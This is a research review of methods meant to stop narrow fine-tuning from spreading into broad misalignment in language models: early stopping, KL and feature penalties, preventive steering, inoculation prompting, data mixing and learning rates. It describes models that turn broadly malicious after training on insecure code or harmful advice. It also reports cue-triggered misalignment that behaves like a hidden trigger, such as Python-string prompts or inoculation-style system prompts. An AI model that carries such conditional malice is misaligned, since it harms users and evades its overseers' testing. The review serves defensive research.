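Varma and colleagues tested this mainly on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough real data that they mostly relied on the general rule. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the networks using the general rule did not.

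The theory also predicted, before anyone had reported it, that networks would stop generalizing if training continued on too small a subset of the same data. The researchers tested this on networks that had learned addition perfectly. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on other sums fell to nearly zero. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at partial accuracy, which the theory had allowed for but not required.

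These successful predictions are good evidence for the account, at least in small arithmetic networks with weight decay. However, grokking also occurs without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalized without it while their weights kept growing, and argues that this contradicts the efficiency account. Growing weights alone don't establish a contradiction, because efficiency compares weights at equal logits, and the logits may have grown too. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

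The strength of weight decay affects how soon networks generalize. In 356 runs, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that nearly all networks grokked once the weight-decay coefficient reached 1.0. Weight decay made less difference when data was plentiful or networks were wider.

### When both rules are general

A model choosing between accuracy and length differs from a network learning addition because, if the longer answer is always the accurate one, both rules correctly predict comparisons the model has never seen. Neither rule becomes less efficient as data accumulates, so there is no critical dataset size. Weight decay would favor whichever rule needs smaller weights, however many comparisons the trainers collect.

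Exceptions change this, because the model must also memorize the comparisons that the length rule gets wrong. Suppose the accuracy rule needs 500 units of weight, the length rule needs 100, and each memorized comparison needs 1. Pure memorization needs more weight than the accuracy rule after 500 comparisons, but the length rule with its exceptions needs more only after 400 exceptions. Reaching 400 exceptions takes 20,000 comparisons if 2% of them are exceptions, or 2,000 if 20% are.

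On this argument, the size of the dataset matters only insofar as it changes the number of separating examples. This would explain why more data of the same kind didn't help in Moya and colleagues' experiments. Their result doesn't test the argument, though, because they didn't measure the efficiency of the two rules.

The argument also applies to how broadly a preference generalizes, but its prediction there is less welcome. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, the general tendency to give bad advice was more efficient, in a similar sense, than the narrow one. If so, weight decay on a LoRA adapter should favor the general tendency, because it pulls the change made by fine-tuning toward zero. Weight decay on the full model works differently because it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their values before fine-tuning.

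Varma and colleagues expect less clear-cut results outside arithmetic. Their sharp switch between memorizing and general circuits requires that there be no circuits of intermediate efficiency, while a realistic model combines many circuits. Efficiency is also harder to define for a circuit that doesn't fit the training data perfectly, such as the length rule, which gets 2% of comparisons wrong.

All of this applies to language-model values only by analogy. There appear to be no experiments that vary weight decay or dropout in a chat model and measure whether its preferences follow the intended concept or an incidental feature. The closest evidence is the BERT result, where a stronger L2 penalty didn't help.

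### Early stopping in language models

The evidence on early stopping is stronger. Stopping early preserves whatever the network learns first. The image classifiers trained on the average loss learned the incidental feature first, so early stopping hurt their performance on the small groups. A language model fine-tuned on insecure code may learn the coding habit first and the broader misalignment later, in which case stopping early could leave it with only the coding habit.

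In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on 12 open models. They trained separate versions of each model on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, and saved copies (checkpoints) during the roughly 40 training steps. They then scored completions of 240 prompts about subjects such as deception and violence. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

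Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. In five of them, some checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill without significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of it by step 8 with one seed and all of it with the other. In the other two combinations, the last safe checkpoints had learned 75% and 87% of the skill.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic. A checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment can still be slightly misaligned, and the researchers used the same prompts to identify safe checkpoints and to report success. The right stopping point also varied. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer would have to test each run.

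Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned before any of them had learned 90% of the task, on average after 38.6% of the task progress. The test prompts asked about harm and safety, which bad medical advice also concerns, so some of this "misalignment" was close to the trained behavior. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, early stopping prevented the decline in four of six cases while the models still learned at least 90% of the medical task.

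Zhang and colleagues found a similarly close link between learning the task and becoming misaligned. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules and looked for runs that were better aligned than others with the same or higher training loss. The differences they found shrank as they added test questions. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. For training data like this, stopping early may reduce misalignment mainly because the model has learned less overall.

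## Penalties and added data that limit how far a change spreads

Stopping training early limits everything a model learns from a dataset. A developer who wants to teach the model one narrow behavior and otherwise leave it unchanged needs a more selective method. Some methods penalize the model for moving away from its original state. Others change the training data, or the model's activations during training, so that a broad change no longer helps the model fit the data.

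*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) compared five such methods that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. The company wants to prevent emergent misalignment while still letting customers teach the model new things, so the researchers measured both how far misbehavior spread and how well the model learned its training task.

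### Penalties for moving away from the original model

A KL penalty adds a term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta_0$ is the original (reference) model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence at each token of the training answers. With a LoRA adapter, the software can get the original model's probabilities by switching the adapter off, without storing a second model.

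The penalty interferes most with tasks whose answers the original model gives very low probabilities. For example, suppose only two tokens are possible, the training answers always use the first, and the original model gives that token a probability of 1%. The total loss is then lowest when the trained model gives it a probability of 99.6% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 64% at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 28% at $\lambda = 1$. If the original probability were one in a million, the trained model's probability would be only about 69% even at $\lambda = 0.1$.

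The second penalty, called LDIFS, acts on the model's internal features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0} \rVert_2^2$$

The vector $x$ contains the activations at every token from every fifth layer. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the two models' activations, whether or not the difference affects the output.

### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

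Preventive steering is less intuitive, because it pushes the model toward the unwanted trait while it trains. The researchers first have the original model answer questions under an "evil" system prompt and under a "helpful" one. The average difference between the two sets of activations at layer $l$ gives a direction $e^l$. During fine-tuning, they add this direction to the model's activations:

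$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + \alpha\, e^l$$

If a more malicious model would fit the bad training answers better, the added direction already supplies the malice, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The researchers remove the direction after training.

Inoculation prompting also limits how far a change spreads, by adding an instruction to the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without that prompt but still often used capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behavior everywhere.

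This can also work on an incidental feature. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a Llama model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and all others had low ones. The test set reversed this. With the best prompt, telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. The researchers didn't need examples that separated ambiance from sentiment, but they did need to know about the feature, and prompts that named the wrong one worked much worse.

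The wording of the prompt also matters. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, prompts that drew out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in an experiment on sycophancy, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective.

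### Mixing in other data

The last approach adds ordinary, well-behaved conversations to the fine-tuning set. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a large collection of requests and answers. They tried choosing examples at random, and they also tried scoring each example $d$ by how much worse a misaligned model predicts its answer:

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{0}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{0}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

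$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the original model's average loss per token on the answer. $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$ is the same loss averaged over several models the researchers had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops very low losses from producing huge scores. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. The researchers call this a perplexity gap because perplexity is another way of expressing the same loss.

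A high-scoring example is therefore a separating example that nobody had to design.

Many of the top examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so the researchers dropped answers with words such as "sorry" near the start. In the results below, "selected data" means the high-scoring examples left after this filtering.

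### Results on bad medical advice

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. They then asked it the standard questions about unrelated matters and 30 held-out medical questions, and a language model judged each answer. Giving bad medical advice counts as having learned the task, because it stands in for any narrow behavior a developer might want to teach.

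| Method | General: misaligned | General: incoherent | Medical: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.08% | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Fine-tuning, no defense | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% |
| Feature-distance penalty, λ = 1 | 20.21% | 11.08% | 51.27% |
| Preventive steering, α = 5 | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% |
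| 5% random data | 4.42% | 13.33% | 52.00% |
| 5% selected data | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% |

The KL penalty and the selected data reduced general misalignment by about the same amount, but only the selected data left the medical behavior intact. The KL penalty did better on coherence.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. For a similar dataset of bad legal advice, the paper reports both 2.21% and 2.96% general misalignment under the same KL setting. The gap between 1.58% and 1.48% is well within that variation. The gap in medical learning is much larger, and it runs in the same direction in the other three domains (law, security and insecure code).

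The penalty's strength doesn't explain the gap either, at least among the values tested. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the model learned the medical task fully but still gave misaligned answers to 10.25% of the general questions. At $\lambda = 0.3$, general misalignment disappeared, but the model learned little of the medical task, with only 6.60% bad medical answers. A value between 0.03 and 0.1 might do somewhat better than either of those two.

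Preventive steering can do better than the table shows. With $\alpha = 1.5$ instead of 5, general misalignment was 1.46%, medical misalignment was 49.53%, and only 1.12% of the general answers were incoherent. These results are about as good as those from selected data, with better coherence. But the same setting worked poorly on legal advice, where general misalignment was still 7.21% and the model learned only about half as much of the task. A developer couldn't have known in advance which strength would suit which dataset.

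The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It neither reduced misalignment nor slowed learning of the medical task, which suggests that it was too weak. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against penalizing features in general.

Results were less consistent on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Adding 5% selected data cut its general misalignment after medical training from 35.42% to 7.89%, and random data cut it to 11.33%. On legal and security advice, random data did slightly better than selected data. At 50% added data, selected data did better again, with 0.42% misalignment on the medical set against 1.29% for random data. Selection seems to help, but the size of the benefit depends on the model and on how much data the developer adds.

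### The cost on tasks far from the model's habits

Kaczér and colleagues then trained the 7B model on harmless tasks. In one, they redefined arithmetic operators. If + and × swap meanings, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2 in ordinary notation, so the answer is 8 instead of 10. A model can learn this only by giving answers that its earlier training made very unlikely.

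Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on three versions of this task to 30–38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as without training. The other four methods left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. On the same kind of problem with the usual meanings, the KL-penalized model scored 48.2%, higher than any of the others, so the penalty only stopped the model from learning the unfamiliar rule.

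The results were less discouraging in a more realistic test, where the researchers trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model initially scored zero, then reached 41.6% without a defense and 44.6% with the KL penalty. Learning a new language evidently conflicted less directly with the model's habits than learning a new meaning for the plus sign. The redefined operators are a deliberate stress test, and it is unclear how many real customers have similar tasks.

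Reinforcement learning changed the ranking again. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to reason through school math problems with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO, no defense | 90.7% |
| With KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.7% |
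| With KL penalty, strength 1 | 61.3% |
| With preventive steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventive steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
| With inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| With 5% added data | 91.3% |

Preventive steering either canceled the benefit of training or left the model worse than before. This is probably because steering makes the model's own answers bad, leaving few good ones to reinforce, whereas fine-tuning on demonstrations supplies the right answers. The test measured only whether the model learned math and used no data that causes misalignment, so it can't show which defenses would work against misalignment from reinforcement learning.

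### Why another comparison favored the KL penalty

In an earlier experiment on selective generalization, from 2025, the methods ranked differently. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and had about 300 examples of good assistant behavior. Mixing these examples into the training data didn't reliably prevent misalignment, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it hurt performance on the task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples worked better than both mixing and several more elaborate methods.

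The disagreement might come from the quality of the data but not the amount, because 5% of Kaczér and colleagues' 5,400 examples is only 270. The 300 examples came from a dataset of preference pairs, in which some preferred answers were good only compared with the rejected ones. Results improved when the researchers mixed in a more varied safety dataset. In Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment, general misalignment was 4.42% with randomly chosen data and 1.58% with the KL penalty, and selecting the data closed that gap. Data selection is therefore a plausible reason why mixing caught up with the penalty.

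The KL penalty interfered with the medical task much more in one experiment than in the other, probably because the researchers computed it on different text. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the bad medical answers themselves, so the task loss pulled the model toward those answers while the penalty pulled it back. In the earlier experiment, the penalty applied to unrelated conversations, so the model could still change its medical answers.

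A penalty on separate text is in fact closely related to mixing in data. Suppose the original model $\pi_0$ writes the added answers itself. The average loss of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, on those answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\pi_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$$

Training doesn't change the first term on the right, the entropy of the original model's answers. Lowering the loss on these answers therefore lowers a KL divergence from the original model, though with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes adding answers the model wrote itself when its original safety data isn't public. Added answers also differ from a KL penalty because the penalty uses the full set of probabilities at each token instead of one sampled answer, and because answers from another source can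 also teach the model that source's style.

Kaczér and colleagues tried adding answers that the model had written itself. With 5% of these answers added, the 7B model's general misalignment after medical training was 4.50%, about the same as with random data from the collection. Coherence improved, and it improved greatly in the 32B model. So who wrote the added answers seems to affect coherence more than misalignment.

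Differences in tuning and measurement may explain some of the rest. The earlier experiment counted any answer with an alignment score below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a cutoff of 30. A method that leaves many slightly bad answers would look much worse with the cutoff of 80. In the earlier experiment, longer training also improved the trade-off under a KL penalty, and Kaczér and colleagues trained for only one epoch. Separating these explanations would require comparing training on a set of selected examples with computing a KL penalty on the same set, using the same model and cutoff.

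The best method also depends on what the developer wants to generalize. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of narrow against broad misalignment favor any method that restricts generalization indiscriminately, but developers usually want some of what the model learns to generalize. In one of their nine setups, the training answers gave reckless advice, in French, about extreme sports. The goal was for the model to speak French on every topic without giving reckless advice on any of them.

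Riché and colleagues computed the KL penalty on separate, neutral text, as in the earlier experiment, and picked the best of three strengths for each setup. It still did worst overall of the four existing methods they tested, which included inoculation prompting and preventive steering. This is expected, because the penalty discourages any change in the model's ordinary conversations and treats a switch to French the same as a switch to malice. At any strength, it can restrict a preference's reach but can't single out the preference the developer wants to restrict. The exact ranking is uncertain because the results varied widely between setups and the strongest penalty they tried was 0.1.

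### Misalignment that returns with a cue

All these results rely on test questions that look nothing like the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested questions that resemble it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. Without a system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

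The cue can be a topic. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These answers weren't about poisoned fish, so the model still had the broader trait but showed it in a narrower range of contexts.

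Training on good chat answers discourages a model from being malicious in chat, but it doesn't distinguish "write insecure code" from "be malicious whenever the conversation looks like code", because both rules fit the mixture. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test whether such cues trigger malicious behavior, so the 1.48% in their medical experiment may understate how often the model would misbehave when a question merely sounds medical.

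Training on good data afterward helped more. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models already misaligned by insecure code and trained them on 10,000 good chat examples. The misalignment rate with the Python cue was then 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the cue but still low.

Inoculation prompting can create new cues that trigger the bad behavior. After training on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code did this. The inoculated model apparently learned to associate the bad behavior with system prompts of a certain form.

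The effect is smaller when the model trains on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the prompt was restored if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's. Harmless variants of the prompt no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. But self-written answers didn't substantially reduce the effect in Qwen3-32B.

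Riché and colleagues tried to avoid cues by replacing the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter. They trained one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, attached it while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded the first. No prompt during training described the bad behavior, so a later prompt can't easily trigger it, and in three setups the researchers found no new cues from the basic version. The method also suppressed traits that a prompt couldn't draw out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it. But the model kept less of the desired trait than with inoculation prompting, and variants that kept more of it brought back some of the cues.

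### Penalizing only a few features

The feature-distance penalty treats every change in activations alike. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize only the features that cause misalignment, and only when they move in the harmful direction. To find them, they compare the original Llama-3.1-8B with a copy misaligned by bad financial advice, then test features for a causal effect much as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-4o. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

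$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \max\left(0,\; z_k^{(\theta)} - z_k^{(0)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model in training and in the original. A mirrored term covers features that fall.

Penalizing twenty features from the financial data was enough to reduce misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, including health, law and insecure code. Learning of the narrow task fell by about 4% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing randomly chosen features worked much less well. Across the six domains, the method also had a better trade-off than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or preventive steering.

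These figures come from a penalty strength of 13,000, while Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths only up to 1. The two penalties use different units, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap makes it more likely that the untargeted penalty failed because it was too weak.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu got these results after one epoch. When they kept training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one didn't prevent this, but replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's removed the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, carried by features outside the twenty they had chosen to penalize. A new search found some of these features, and penalizing them too kept misalignment lower. The model was still training on bad financial advice, and a general tendency to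 give bad advice still fit that data well.

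## Learning rate, batch size and length of training

The learning rate, batch size and length of training affect the path a network takes to a solution but, unlike a penalty, don't change which solutions have the lowest loss. Two networks that take different paths can both fit the data and yet rely on different features.

### Which patterns a network learns first

Image classifiers usually do best when training starts with a large learning rate and lowers it later, which researchers call annealing. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) compared starting rates of 0.1 and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network that started at 0.01 did better on both training images and new ones until the 60th epoch, when the researchers lowered both rates. The network that started at 0.1 then overtook it and finished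 with 90.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 84.9%.

They argue that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns different patterns. Some patterns are easy to fit because a straight boundary separates the classes, but they are noisy, so the network needs many examples to place the boundary accurately. Other patterns need a more complicated boundary but hardly vary, so a network can memorize them from a few examples.

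Li and colleagues (not the Li who wrote *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*) illustrate this with a dataset in which 20% of examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorizable one, and 60% both. With a large learning rate, the updates add too much noise to the weights for the network to keep the precise values that the memorizable pattern requires. The network first learns the noisy pattern, from the 80% of examples that contain it, and memorizes the other after the rate is lowered. With a small rate, the network memorizes first. The examples that contain both patterns then have almost no loss left, so the network learns the noisy pattern from only 20% of the data. The researchers proved a version of this for a two-layer network.

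They also tested the idea by adding a small patch to most CIFAR-10 images. The patch indicated the class, so a network could memorize this incidental feature. During training, 64% of the images had a patch over a photograph, 16% had only a patch, and 20% had only a photograph. The table gives accuracy on new photographs without a patch.

| Training images | Small rate | Large starting rate |
|---|---|---|
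| 10,000 photographs, no patches | 65% | 76% |
| Full set, patches on most images | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Full set, no patches | 83% | 90% |

With patches present, the small-rate network did only slightly better than if it had seen just the 10,000 clean photographs, while the large-rate network did almost as well as if there had been no patches. When the researchers kept the rate small but added random noise to the network's activations early in training, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 81.4%, which is good evidence that noise causes much of the large rate's advantage.

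Under this theory, large learning rates favor patterns that a straight boundary can separate. If the incidental feature is such a pattern, as color often is, a large rate should lead the network to learn it first. The theory therefore doesn't imply that large rates always protect against incidental features.

### Larger rates and easy incidental features

Barsbey and colleagues tested incidental features that are easier to learn than the intended ones. Besides the colored digits and the digits paired with photographs, they used pairs of digits in which the left digit determined the label and a brighter right digit usually matched it. They also used artificial data, corrupted photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. Their networks ranged from small fully connected ones to ResNets, a common family of image networks, and a pretrained transformer.

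Most experiments used a constant learning rate and ran until the network classified every training image correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the rates tried, measured on test images where the incidental feature no longer predicted the label. For the celebrity photographs, it gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data and network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
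| Colored digits, fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored digits, ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored digits, ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Pairs of digits, ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Digits with photographs, ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Celebrity photographs, pretrained transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

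Networks trained with larger learning rates were generally more accurate and, based on measurements of which pixels influenced their answers, relied less on incidental features. The choice of rate mattered much more for the large ResNets than for the fully connected network. The pretrained transformer, which is the closest of these to a language model, gained only about seven points.

The researchers also varied other training settings in ResNet18 one at a time, including momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.

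| Setting varied | Colored digits | Digits with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3% to 92.2% | 24.3% to 47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4% to 90.3% | 26.0% to 46.2% |
| Momentum | 68.4% to 91.2% | 25.9% to 46.4% |
| L1 penalty | 72.9% to 90.3% | 24.7% to 46.1% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7% to 89.7% | 24.2% to 47.1% |
| L2 penalty, with a large learning rate | 92.2% to 94.3% | 46.9% to 48.3% |

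The best results for each setting are similar. On the pairs of digits, the best batch size and the best L2 penalty did slightly better than the best learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues' case for large learning rates depends partly on a separate advantage, that the resulting networks keep more of their accuracy when many of their neurons are removed.

Momentum and batch size may work so well because they partly do the same thing as the learning rate. With momentum $m$, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights $1/(1-m)$ times as far per step as it would without momentum. Raising momentum from 0.1 to 0.99, the range in this experiment, therefore lengthens the steps about 90-fold. The learning rates varied by a similar factor, 150-fold for the colored digits and 100-fold for the digits with photographs. Smaller batches make each update noisier, because it averages over fewer examples,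 and allow more updates per epoch. Li and colleagues mention that several studies of large batches treat them as closely related to small learning rates. A developer who enlarges the batch to speed up training, without changing the learning rate, might therefore make the model rely more on incidental features.

### How a few mistakes can dominate a batch

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large rates work by making the network confidently wrong about the separating examples:

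1. The network learns the easy incidental feature first, whatever the learning rate. It now gets most examples right and the separating examples wrong.
2. With a large rate, the weights and logits grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.
3. The loss on a confident right answer is close to zero, while the loss on a wrong answer keeps growing with confidence. The separating examples soon account for most of the loss.
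4. The updates then come mainly from those examples, and they weaken the parts of the network that rely on the incidental feature.

For example, take a batch of 40 with one separating example, the same 2.5% share as in the colored digits. Suppose the network follows the incidental feature and prefers its chosen label by a margin $m$, the difference between the two logits. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for each of the 39 right answers and $\log(1+e^{m})$ for the wrong one. The separating example's share of the total loss is

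$$\frac{\log(1+e^{m})}{\log(1+e^{m})+39\log(1+e^{-m})}$$

An update depends on the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the margin changed. The separating example's share of the gradient grows more slowly.

| Margin | Share of the loss | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 34.0% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 79.2% |

The gradient from the single exception balances the gradient from the other 39 examples when $e^m = 39$, or at a margin $m$ of about 3.7. An average update strengthens the incidental feature below that margin and weakens it above.

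A large step can carry the margin well past this point, and a strong correction follows. With small steps, the network can memorize the exception before the network's margins become large. The exception then also has little loss, so nothing pushes the network away from the incidental feature.

Several of Barsbey and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from separating examples. With a learning rate of 0.1, networks trained on colored digits relied on color early in training and relied on it less later. But the learning rate could affect both the loss share and the accuracy without one causing the other. A stronger test would be to train with a large learning rate, cap the loss on separating examples, and check whether the benefit disappeared.

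The researchers also prove that if the network follows the incidental feature, the separating examples' share of the loss approaches 100% as the logits grow. This doesn't guarantee that the network will find the intended feature once it abandons the incidental one. A second proof, about which parts of the network receive the largest updates, assumes that the part using the intended feature has already settled.

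The period of high learning rate can be short. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Barsbey and colleagues started with a rate of 0.1 and cut it to 0.001 at different points. Networks got nearly the full benefit of the high rate if the cut came after 1,000 steps, or about two epochs. In another experiment, training further after the network had fitted every training image hardly changed its test accuracy, whether the rate was high or low. For these classifiers, the learning rate early in training mattered more than the length of training.

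### Conditions for the effect

The mechanism works only if the incidental feature gives the wrong answer in some training examples. Otherwise, the network never makes the confident mistakes that would correct its reliance on that feature. For example, a larger learning rate would not teach a CoinRun agent to seek the coin rather than the end of the level if every training level had its coin at the end.

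Examples that separate a simple feature from a more reliable one may also be too weak a signal. In the 2020 experiments on simplicity bias, networks kept using a simple feature that was wrong for 5% of the training examples, whatever the learning rate. The more reliable features may have been too hard to learn even with some training pressure toward them.

A learning rate that is too high also makes training diverge, meaning that each step overshoots by more than the last and the loss grows. Barsbey and colleagues stopped raising the rate when any run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy, so their finding that larger rates are better applies only below that limit. The highest rates in their experiments ranged from 0.75 for a small network on artificial data to 0.0001 for the pretrained transformer, so a developer would have to find the limit for each model.

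A mislabeled example would receive the same extra weight as a separating example. In the batch of 40, it would also account for 95% of the loss at a margin of 5. This could be a serious problem for preference data, since people often disagree about which answer is better. DPO uses the same logistic loss, so the same arithmetic applies, but we can't tell from the image experiments whether large learning rates would help or harm a language model trained on noisy comparisons.

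### Training loss and broad misalignment

The datasets that cause emergent misalignment usually contain no examples that separate narrow bad behavior from broad bad behavior. A dataset of reckless financial advice, for instance, includes no good answers on other topics. Barsbey and colleagues' mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect a high learning rate to keep the bad behavior narrow. The learning rate mainly affects how thoroughly the model learns the data.

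Zhang and colleagues usually found more misalignment at lower training loss. To test whether a better learning-rate schedule could reach the same loss with less misalignment, they tried 29 schedules on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and one dataset of risky financial advice. In some schedules the rate fell along a smooth cosine curve, with or without restarts, while in others it rose and fell repeatedly. In the cosine schedules, the warm-up, the initial period in which the rate climbs to its peak, ranged from 5 to 80 of about 300 steps.

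Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. On the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, it was about 16 points out of 100, which would be a useful improvement if it were real. But 29 runs make 406 pairs, so the largest difference on a short test will often be large by chance. The difference shrank as they added questions.

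| Number of questions | Questions testing for harm | Ordinary user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 points | 9.9 points |
| 50 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 200 | not listed | 4.1 |
| 320 | 1.5 | not listed |

No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss. The reported correlations imply that loss accounted for about 71% of the variation in alignment scores on the 320 harm questions, but only about 26% on the 200 ordinary ones.

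This is fairly strong evidence that the shape of the schedule matters little for this model and dataset. It is weaker evidence about the size of the learning rate, since the example training curves use peak rates of only 0.00001 and 0.00003. All the runs trained LoRA adapters, so full fine-tuning could behave differently.

### Comparing learning rates at the same loss

If misalignment depends mostly on how much a model has learned, simply comparing two learning rates can be misleading. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model at a low rate and another at ten times that rate, for the same number of steps. The first copy ends with a training loss of 1.4 and gives misaligned answers 3% of the time, while the second ends with a loss of 1.0 and gives them 20% of the time.

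The low rate may look safer only because the first model had learned less. If the second model was also misaligned 3% of the time when its loss was 1.4, the higher rate only made it learn the same things faster, and stopping that run early would have worked equally well. To check, the developer can save checkpoints from both runs and compare those with equal loss. If the low-rate checkpoints are still less misaligned, the rate has changed what the model learns as well as how much.

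Schreiber and Goldstein report a promising result that lacks this comparison. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so they couldn't use early stopping on GPT-4o. Instead, they trained it on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment seen at the default rate and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. On a ten-point alignment scale, the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code fell from 2.38 points to 0.56.

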